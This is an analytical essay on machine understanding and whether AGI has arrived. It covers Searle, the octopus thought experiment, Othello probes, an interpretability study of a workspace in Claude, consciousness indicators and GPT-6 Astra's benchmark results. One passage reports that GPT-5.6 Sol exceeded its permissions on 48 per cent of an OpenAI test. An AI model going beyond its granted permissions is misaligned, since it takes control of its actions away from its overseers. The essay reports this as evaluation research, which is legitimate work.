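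Machine learning makes it harder to defend Searle's claim that a computer's symbols get their meaning only from programmers and users. No programmer decided what the numbers inside a language model would stand for, and researchers have to find out by experiment. Searle could answer that the meaning comes from the people who wrote the training text.

Nonzero's own definition of understanding lies between the two that Goldstein and Stanovsky offer. Under it, a system understands if it processes information in ways functionally comparable to those critical to understanding in the human brain. The definition doesn't require felt experience, but it excludes Block's table, and research on brains and models could help determine whether a system meets it.

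### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a newer argument against understanding in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is excellent at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself.

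The octopus can keep up with small talk. When the islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because it has seen similar replies to similar messages. But when a bear attacks and the islander grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them, Bender and Koller say the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. They take meaning to be a link between words and something outside language, and argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn that link.

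The example makes a claim about performance as well as meaning. Bender and Koller gave the plea about the bear to GPT-2, a language model of the time, and its replies were useless. Current models give sensible advice about bears. They trained on an enormous amount of text, including descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons, whereas the octopus heard only two people chatting. Systems can learn to do more from text than the example implied, so it now looks weak as an argument against functional understanding.

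The claim about meaning is harder to settle. Bender and Koller can say that a model trained only on text still wouldn't recognise a stick if it saw one. Nonzero answers that several companies have connected their models to image recognition, so a user can point a phone at an apple, ask what it is and get a recipe for apple pie. Like the robot reply to Searle, this answer allows for the possibility that text alone is not enough.

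Another answer is that people often talk about things they have never encountered. A schoolchild can refer to Julius Caesar because her words are connected, through books and teachers, to people who knew him. The octopus's word "coconut" is likewise connected to coconuts through the two islanders. But the child also has many words for things she has seen and touched, and it isn't obvious that a system could get the meaning of all its words through other people.

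### Board games

To test whether models learn anything beyond patterns in strings, researchers have trained them on games. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from Othello, a game played with discs on a grid. They didn't give it the board or the rules. They also trained a simpler program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal numbers which discs were on which squares, and the probe was nearly always right. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the model predicted moves legal in that position.

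The second step matters because a probe can find information that a model never uses. In 2024 Adam Karvonen found a similar internal representation of the board in a model trained on written chess games, along with an estimate of the players' skill.

The Othello models learned from form alone to track the discs on a board that their training text never described, which the octopus argument would lead us to doubt. But no amount of text determines everything about the world in the way that a list of moves determines an Othello position. Nobody would claim, either, that an Othello program has a mind because it tracks the discs.

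### A workspace inside Claude

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) presents the sceptical view of larger models. On this view, a model given "smoke" produces "fire" because the words often occur together as cause and effect. Its inference consists of choosing a likely next word, and the result resembles reasoning because the training text contains so much human reasoning.

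This describes how a model learns and what it produces, but not what happens in between. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published evidence about that in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). They looked inside several Claude models for states that the model is ready to put into words. They started from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the human brain run in parallel without our awareness, and that a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that makes it available to the rest of the brain.

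Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the model's state at one layer affects its state at the last layer, where the next word is chosen. Averaged over a thousand sample texts, this gives a table of numbers for each layer:

J = average of ∂(state at the last layer) / ∂(state at this layer)

Multiplying the model's current state by J and scoring the result as the last layer would produces a ranked list of words. The averaging separates words that the state generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, from words that happen to follow in one particular text.

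When the model read the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps of this kind produced the matching answer in 70 per cent of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step. So the model works out an animal first and uses it to get the number, rather than just connecting "webs" with "8".

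Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to find processes that bypass these patterns. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Writing Spanish seems to be automatic for the model, as keeping our balance is for us, while naming the language or reasoning about it depends on what they call the "J-space".

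The J-space never accounts for more than about a tenth of the model's activity. In one experiment, the researchers split the pattern for each concept into the part inside the J-space, which was about 6 or 7 per cent of it, and the part outside. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, then replaced one part of its pattern with the same part of another concept's pattern. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the part outside. When they fully suppressed the strongest J-space patterns, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed almost completely at problems with an unstated middle step.

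#### What the researchers claim

Gurnee and colleagues claim to have found something that works like "access consciousness", meaning that information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. They take no position on whether the models have phenomenal consciousness (felt experience). Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses the phrase "consciously accessible", which is easy to misread as a claim about feeling. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

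Claude sometimes describes its own processing in the language of experience. When researchers suppressed part of its J-space, these descriptions remained fluent but became detached and mechanical. The same thing happened when Claude described how a person feels on opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. The J-space seems to help Claude write about anyone's experience, so the result is poor evidence that Claude has any of its own.

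The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, so it shows "prompt injection", a trick for slipping hidden instructions to a model, as two separate words. Some of its lists make no sense to the researchers, and it finds little in the first third of the layers. Other groups have begun to check the work. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, reproduced some of the findings on a model that anyone can download.

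### Indicators of consciousness

We can't draw a conclusion about consciousness from a finding about structure without a theory of what consciousness requires. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and many co-authors proposed a method for doing this. They derived a list of "indicator properties" from each of several scientific theories of consciousness. These are features that a system should have if the theory is right and consciousness depends on computation. They then checked AI systems for these features. A system with more of them is a better candidate for consciousness.

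The method examines internal processes because behaviour is especially misleading here. A language model learns from billions of sentences in which people describe their feelings, so we would expect it to write similar sentences whether or not it felt anything. In 2023 the group concluded that no existing system was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one.

The latest version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2026), has 20 authors, including David Chalmers. It treats indicators as evidence that should raise or lower our confidence that a system is conscious, not as a pass-or-fail checklist.

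Four of the indicators come from global workspace theory. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, assess Anthropic's findings at the company's invitation. The commentary that Butlin and Long wrote with Derek Shiller and Dillon Plunkett compares the findings with these four conditions, roughly as follows:

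| Condition | What the theory requires | Evidence in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | Specialised subsystems that work in parallel | Not shown; the model may consist of many overlapping circuits |
| Bottleneck | A workspace with limited capacity | Few patterns are active at once, but the lens may miss concepts |
| Global broadcast | The contents of the workspace reach every module | The contents have a wide influence, which may not amount to the same thing |
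| Selection | The present contents affect what enters next | Earlier steps in reasoning shape later ones, but nobody knows how information gets in |

Butlin and his co-authors call the findings the most significant evidence of consciousness yet from studying the mechanisms inside language models. They are convinced that some of the model's internal states have a privileged role, but less sure that these form a unified workspace. They think the results should modestly increase our confidence that language models have felt experience, but remain highly uncertain.

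It is reasonable to update only modestly on evidence about a system's structure, because the weight of that evidence depends on how credible the theory connecting structure to experience is. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance to the view that a global workspace is enough for felt experience, whatever it is made of, and a 50 per cent chance to Claude having one. Together these contribute 10 per cent (0.2 × 0.5) to her confidence that Claude feels something. If new experiments raise the chance that Claude has a workspace to 80 per cent, the contribution rises to 16 per cent. Even if she were certain that Claude has one, it would rise only to 20 per cent.

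Butlin and his co-authors also describe a weakness in their method. Scientists developed these theories to explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states in people. Both kinds of state occur in a living brain inside a body, so a theory can explain the difference without mentioning life or bodies, even if consciousness depends on them. A workspace might therefore be enough for consciousness in a human brain but not in a computer. Someone who accepts biological naturalism could accept all the evidence about Claude without concluding that it is conscious.

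The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, go further. They think that being conscious of information is the same thing as having it enter the workspace, and that there is nothing more to explain. They asked Anthropic for tests like those they use on people. When a person sees something barely visible, brain activity tends to settle suddenly into one state or another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a blend of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, Claude's state changed smoothly with the proportions, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, it switched sharply to one country or the other.

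Dehaene and Naccache still see large differences. Claude has no body that could give it pain or pleasure, and conversations don't change its long-term connections. They expect critics to argue that their theory must be false because Claude "obviously" feels nothing. They reply that this intuition may assume that biological brains have some extra ingredient. That is a fair warning about intuitions, but it doesn't show that the workspace is all there is to consciousness. The J-space is direct evidence of consciousness if we accept their theory, but the experiments alone don't give us enough reason to accept it.

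### Chen and colleagues against Feser

In early 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" we now have generally intelligent artificial systems.

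They started from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. This requires good performance across a broad range of areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They called intelligence a "functional property" that can exist in different materials. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes their three levels of evidence, which are, from lowest to highest, ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning gold medals in academic olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that leading language models had reached the first two levels and pointed out that few people reach the third.

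Within days, the philosopher Edward Feser objected in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) that their definition can't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation. A miner who defines gold as a yellowish metal can "prove" that pyrite is gold. Feser defines intelligence as the connected abilities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. He regards skill at mathematics or language as a result of intelligence, not as intelligence itself.

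Chen and colleagues use "intelligence" to mean what a system can do, while Feser uses it to mean the grasp of concepts that normally explains why people can do such things. Both could be right if a machine can do almost every cognitive task without grasping any concepts. *Turing cycles* (2026), another reply, finds that the *Nature* article also shifts from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term with its own rival definitions.

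Feser's example of the miner would be a fair criticism if Chen and colleagues had claimed that performance proves a grasp of concepts. It has less force against a claim about ability, because a machine that finds a correct proof of a new theorem has the ability to prove theorems, however it found the proof.

Feser's comparison with stage magic has the same problem. He says we know conjurors don't do real magic, however good the show, because their methods are of the wrong kind. He thinks we know in the same way that computers only simulate intelligence, because they respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meaning. He adds that more data or better algorithms would only make the simulation more convincing. But a conjuror who appears to saw an assistant in half hasn't done so, whereas the machine has produced a proof that mathematicians can check. The comparison better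 supports the claim that the machine doesn't know what its proof is about.

On that question, the two sides disagree about more than terminology. Feser says it is a simple conceptual point that a computer's basic structure is in no way sensitive to meaning. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". The lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers, and when they replaced it with "long", Claude answered with the Chinese word for "long". Claude evidently reached its answer using something that was not tied to the shape of a Chinese character.

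Feser can reply that the internal patterns are themselves just numbers in a machine that responds only to their physical properties. That is true, but neurons also respond only to physical signals, electrical and chemical. If that showed that a system grasps no meanings, brains wouldn't grasp any either. Feser can accept this conclusion about brains, because he argues elsewhere that the human intellect is not material. Searle held that brains cause minds, so he would have to explain how cells that respond only to chemistry and voltage can produce a grasp of meaning when chips that respond only to voltage cannot.

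## Whether artificial general intelligence has been reached

Most definitions of AGI concern only ability, so we can ask whether a machine has reached it without deciding whether computers can understand meaning. Chen and colleagues argued in early 2026 that language models had already reached AGI. The claim became much more prominent in September, when the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI used for training, each linked the arrival of AGI to the model GPT-6 Astra.

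### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials.

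In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected everyone to agree on the moment it arrived, but that this hadn't happened. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Earlier in the year, R&D World reported, he had described himself as "70 to 80% there". He expected that within a couple of years AI would do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven. This roughly describes AGI, but he didn't turn it into a test.

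Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. That suspicion is reasonable, since Brockman used the term to launch a product just after Altman had dismissed it.

On 6 September, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He had already said so in March on Lex Fridman's podcast (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). At the time, he defined AGI as an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app soon fades. He conceded that 100,000 such agents would have no chance of building Nvidia. His September post didn't mention the March definition, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Gil Luria,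 a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build a billion-dollar company, but that this was hypothetical until somebody saw it happen.

Within a week, the AGI Society, an association of researchers with its own conference and journal, responded in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that Huang had attempted "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", in a reply quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, and asked whether Huang had a financial reason to declare AGI. Huang does, since Nvidia sells AI chips. That is a good reason not to take his word for it, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. To judge the claim, we have to compare Astra's results with definitions that other people have proposed.

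### ARC-AGI-3

The most detailed independent results come from ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation that runs the series of tests François Chollet began. The first tests were puzzles with coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3, the third in the series, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things and noticing what changes, then plan a way to reach the goal.

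ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test measures how many actions a player uses as well as whether the player finishes. Someone who tried every action might eventually finish a game without learning much about it. To set a human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it hadn't selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level.

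In its better set of results, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about 52 per cent fewer on average. At that average, Astra would need about 19 actions to finish a level that took the median person 40. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

#### Why there are two scores

Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set of runs and 99.9 per cent in another. The model was the same, but ARC Prize connected it to the games through two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information about the game to the model, sends the model's actions back, and determines what the model can still access from earlier turns.

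With the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it had written for itself. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its internal reasoning state between requests, and OpenAI's software condensed long conversations so that the model could keep using earlier work. A person who forgot everything every few minutes except what was in his notebook would be just as clever, but he would do worse on an unfamiliar puzzle than he would with his ordinary memory.

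ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the reasoning effort setting hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better through the adapter with no reasoning effort than through the Standard harness with the maximum. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. This suggests that Astra's failures with the Standard harness were mostly due to losing track of what it had already worked out, not because the games were too hard.

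The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so Astra's 62.7 per cent is the score to compare with its rivals' scores. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra's score is still eight times Sol's.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players didn't lose their memories between moves. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games through the Standard harness. This view has some merit, since anyone who works on a long project depends on knowing what to write down. Still, someone who remembered everything and so needed no notes would hardly be less intelligent.

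ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, but much of what people learn to do has neither. The number of actions measures only how much experience a player needed within the game. It excludes everything Astra had learned in training, which Chollet's original measure of intelligence would count.

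ARC Prize also found in Astra's notes that the model had invented a compact, algebra-like shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they affected one another and which actions to take next. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he called the finding "extraordinarily vindicating" in remarks that the Physics Forums user gleem posted in *On Progress Toward AGI*. He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

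### Results from other tests

Astra's scores vary widely from one test to another:

| Test | What it involves | Score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 97.6% | OpenAI |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% | OpenAI |
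| AutomationBench | Automating workflows with many steps | 41.4% | OpenAI |

A system can solve problems that would trouble professional mathematicians and still fail at more than half of a set of office workflows, possibly because small errors accumulate over many steps. If a system gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, it will complete a 17-step task only about 42 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.42). We can't tell from OpenAI's score whether Astra fails this way.

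We also can't read these percentages as fractions of human ability. Astra's score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 would be excellent if experienced office workers averaged 60 and poor if they averaged 95. Business Standard compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes per task, while Astra took about 40. Astra is clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at using a computer, but we can't infer from this how it compares with a person.

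OpenAI, which had an interest in a good launch, reported four of the five results in the table. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers and test designers warned that Astra's record scores depended on heavily optimised prompts. If they are right, people using ordinary prompts may get worse results.

A result from one system can also make another look better. Within days of these claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The AGI Society points out that a different, more capable model produced the proof, while Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The result may show a lot about what OpenAI can build, but we can't credit Astra with the discovery.

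### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had earlier left OpenAI, made a bet about ten tasks that AI might or might not be able to do by the end of 2027. Gleem reproduces the list, which is roughly as follows:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and characters.
2. Answer similar questions about a new novel.
3. Write engaging obituaries of newspaper quality without inventing anything.
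4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

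According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage said that success at eight or more of the tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Three of the tasks require prize-winning work, which hardly any human has produced, and a system that failed all three could score at most seven. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

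Forrester also accuses Marcus of shifting the debate, because Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. This is a little unfair, since the list of tasks is older than that definition and Marcus didn't invent it to exclude Astra. But he has endorsed two very different standards, because a machine could match a well-educated adult in every respect and still be unable to write an Oscar-winning screenplay.

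At the launch, Marcus said that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. A few days later he said that Astra met one or two. Astra is perhaps closest to meeting the tenth, given its work on the Navier–Stokes proof, though that task requires a system to handle any proof, not just one. ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence about the fourth task, on video games, but many commercial games are larger and faster than ARC Prize's and leave no time to think between moves.

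Even if Marcus's count is right, Astra could still be an AGI. Passing eight tasks was supposed to be strong evidence of generality, but a system could be general without passing that many. Similarly, an Olympic medal is strong evidence that someone is fit, but most fit people have never won one.

### Astra compared with the definitions

We can now set the public evidence beside the definitions:

| Definition | Nearest evidence on Astra | Verdict |
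|---|---|---|
| Open-ended ability that comes with language (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Writes, programs, solves mathematics problems and operates software | Met |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, without human scores | Not tested |
| Matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks (Morris and colleagues' Competent level) | Good results in several fields, but no agreed list of tasks | Not tested |
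| Matches a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Only an older model's score, 57 out of 100 for GPT-5 | Not tested |
| Beats the human median in all ten faculties (based on Burnell and colleagues' profile) | No profile covering all ten | Not tested |
| Acquires any human skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of game levels | Not tested beyond the games |
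| Creates a billion-dollar app (Huang in March) | No reported case | Not tested |
| Does eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | One or two, by Marcus's count | Not met |

Astra clearly meets the easiest definition and, if we accept Marcus's count, fails the hardest. Nobody has run the tests that would show whether it meets the other six. People who say firmly that Astra is or isn't an AGI are usually relying on either the easiest or the hardest definition, or guessing about the ones in between.

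Every row concerns what Astra can do, so none of these verdicts would settle whether it has a mind. But people mix up the questions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many who say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul.

### The case that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas says "we got AGI when we started to have language". He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already general, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Deep Blue could only play chess, and better chess programs would never have led to one that also wrote poems and explained tax forms. Language models could attempt all of these, and later models have mostly done the same kinds of thing better. The change from one task to nearly any task is a good candidate for the step that deserves the name "general", if any single step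 does.

In 2026 Agüera y Arcas added that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader ability. He also pointed out that a language model can use other programs for tasks it does badly. One objection is that language doesn't play this role in people, since brain damage can take away someone's ability to speak or understand words but leave her able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. He replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. That reply seems fair, because his claim is about how these models work, and they needn't be organised as we are.

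The writer Robin Sloan took a similar view in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (January 2026). Sloan argued that generality had been achieved and that we could move on to new questions, although we'll never know exactly which product achieved it first. Forrester also thinks AGI has arrived, though at a low level of competence.

It is hard to decide how much credit a system should get for merely attempting a task. GPT-5.6 Sol was far better than any model from 2023, yet it scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. Agüera y Arcas can say that it was general but bad at these games. But if a bad attempt is enough, a system can be general without being very useful. Morris and colleagues required performance as well as breadth to avoid this problem.

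On this view, AGI arrived about three years before Brockman and Huang said it had. Astra is an AGI, but calling its release the arrival of AGI would be a mistake, because it would be a large improvement in something that already existed.

### The case that something is missing

#### Learning

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet. He expects such a system to be more compact than we are, to have read far less, and to learn and reason much better. Such a system would be superhuman, so this standard is too demanding as a test of human-level ability. But a weaker version of the complaint is reasonable, since people become good at a new job with a tiny fraction of the data that a language model needs.

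The Stratechery interviewer asked Brockman whether AGI would require a model that learns continuously, rather than one that only writes things down. Brockman thought the important thing was whether a system can learn from people and adapt to what they need. He considered it a detail whether the system stores its memories in the model or in a scratchpad, and said that written notes had taken models surprisingly far.

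ARC-AGI-3 gives him some support, because Astra learned unfamiliar games partly by taking notes. But notes suit the rules of a game better than they suit many other skills. A trainee surgeon can write down every step of an operation and still need practice to perform it well. We could test whether notes are enough by giving Astra the same job for six months and seeing whether it improved as much as a new employee would.

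#### Reliability and autonomy

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that the models are astounding but that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had recently asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. The charter's definition excludes systems that need that much supervision, but this was one task with an older model, so it shows little about Astra.

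A system that works alone also has to stay within its instructions. OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while Astra never did, a large improvement at least on the company's own test. But Live Science reports that OpenAI later abandoned its planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. This caution doesn't prove a lack of ability, since a company can have good reasons not to let a very capable system work unsupervised.

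#### Creativity

Ben Goertzel found that Astra let him get more done but lacked a creative spark. However, Axios reports that Astra helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers, which makes it harder to say that the model only repeats what people already know. Most people never produce a new mathematical result or an original work of art, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. Creativity at Goertzel's level would therefore be a strange requirement for a system that is supposed to match an ordinary adult.

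The objections about learning and autonomy are the most serious, because nearly everyone can learn a job and then do it without constant supervision. Nobody has yet shown whether Astra can do this, and those who announce that AGI has been reached should provide the evidence.

### The case against the question

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it doesn't much matter when someone declares AGI. AI as Normal Technology published their essay, "AGI is not a milestone", in 2025, after OpenAI released its o3 model. The economist Tyler Cowen and the business professor Ethan Mollick had already described o3 as a kind of AGI. A year and a half later, people were having much the same argument about Astra, as we would expect if AGI has no obvious threshold.

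Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, because nobody could doubt whether a bomb had exploded, and the bomb affected the world at once. They expect AGI to differ in both respects, because no particular level of ability stands out and a new ability changes the economy only after firms have developed products, trained staff and reorganised their work. This took decades with electricity, computers and the internet. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3 per cent a year.

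Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why there are so many definitions of AGI. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect it to have, but a definition has to describe the system itself, and the same system could have large or small effects depending on how people use it. They conclude that we can only meaningfully call a system AGI after we've seen its effects.

The essay describes a hypothetical future version of o3 that can find any information online and download any program it needs. It could play chess at a superhuman level by downloading a chess engine. Such a system might satisfy some definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many real tasks. Astra's high score in mathematics and low score in office workflows fit this prediction fairly well.

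#### What investors expected

Share prices give some evidence of whether investors treated Huang's announcement as a turning point. On the first trading day after it, Nvidia's shares fell by 2 per cent, while those of CoreWeave, which depends heavily on OpenAI's business, rose by 15 per cent. Luria thought investors were responding to OpenAI's return to the lead, which would be unrelated to AGI as such.

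Halperin considers real interest rates (rates after inflation) a better guide than share prices. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract their money. As a rule of thumb, he says, each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to real rates. If investors expected AI to produce growth of 10 per cent a year, real rates would be near 10 per cent.

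Real interest rates have risen by three or four percentage points since 2021. Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centres, but little of it to Astra. He cites a paper by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields have on average fallen slightly around the release of major models. Investors evidently didn't expect Astra to transform the economy soon. They could be wrong, or they could believe that Astra is an AGI but expect firms to adopt it slowly.

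#### Effects and abilities

Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that a declaration of AGI need not change anything at once, but we could still identify AGI before its effects appear. If Astra outperformed professionals at most jobs in a fair trial, it would meet OpenAI's definition that day, even if firms took thirty years to use it. We would have to wait only if we defined AGI by its effects, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say we shouldn't do.

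Their argument about slow adoption is also weakest for AI research, where an intelligence explosion would start. An AI company can use its own model for research without waiting for other industries to reorganise, and the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI show their staff adopting coding agents within months. Those figures don't establish whether this speeds up research as much as it changes the way people work.

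Marcus has a separate doubt about whether AGI is worth pursuing. R&D World reports that he told an audience at the Royal Society in October 2025 that it "might not even be the right goal, at least right now". His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of molecules. He may be right that narrow systems are a better investment, but AGI could still be clearly defined even if it is the wrong goal.

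#### A border that isn't sharp

Business Today reports that when Brockman shared Huang's post, he wrote that the AGI era was beginning, whether people dated it from Astra, its predecessor or its successor. This makes sense if AGI has no sharp boundary. Childhood doesn't end at a particular minute, but a four-year-old is certainly a child and a forty-year-old isn't. Similarly, there might be no first AGI even if Deep Blue clearly isn't one and some future system clearly is.

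Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years ago, while Marcus thinks that Astra meets only one or two of his ten conditions. They disagree mostly because they use different definitions, and they would still disagree if each definition were perfectly precise. A vague boundary would explain disagreements about models released a few months apart, but not one this large.

More tests would help with some of the definitions, but we couldn't use the results to choose between them. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific part of AGI, and that because the "G" stands for "general", there will probably never be a single test. Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues propose using many tests together. Their methods would give different results for some systems, but each would show which abilities a system had and which it lacked.
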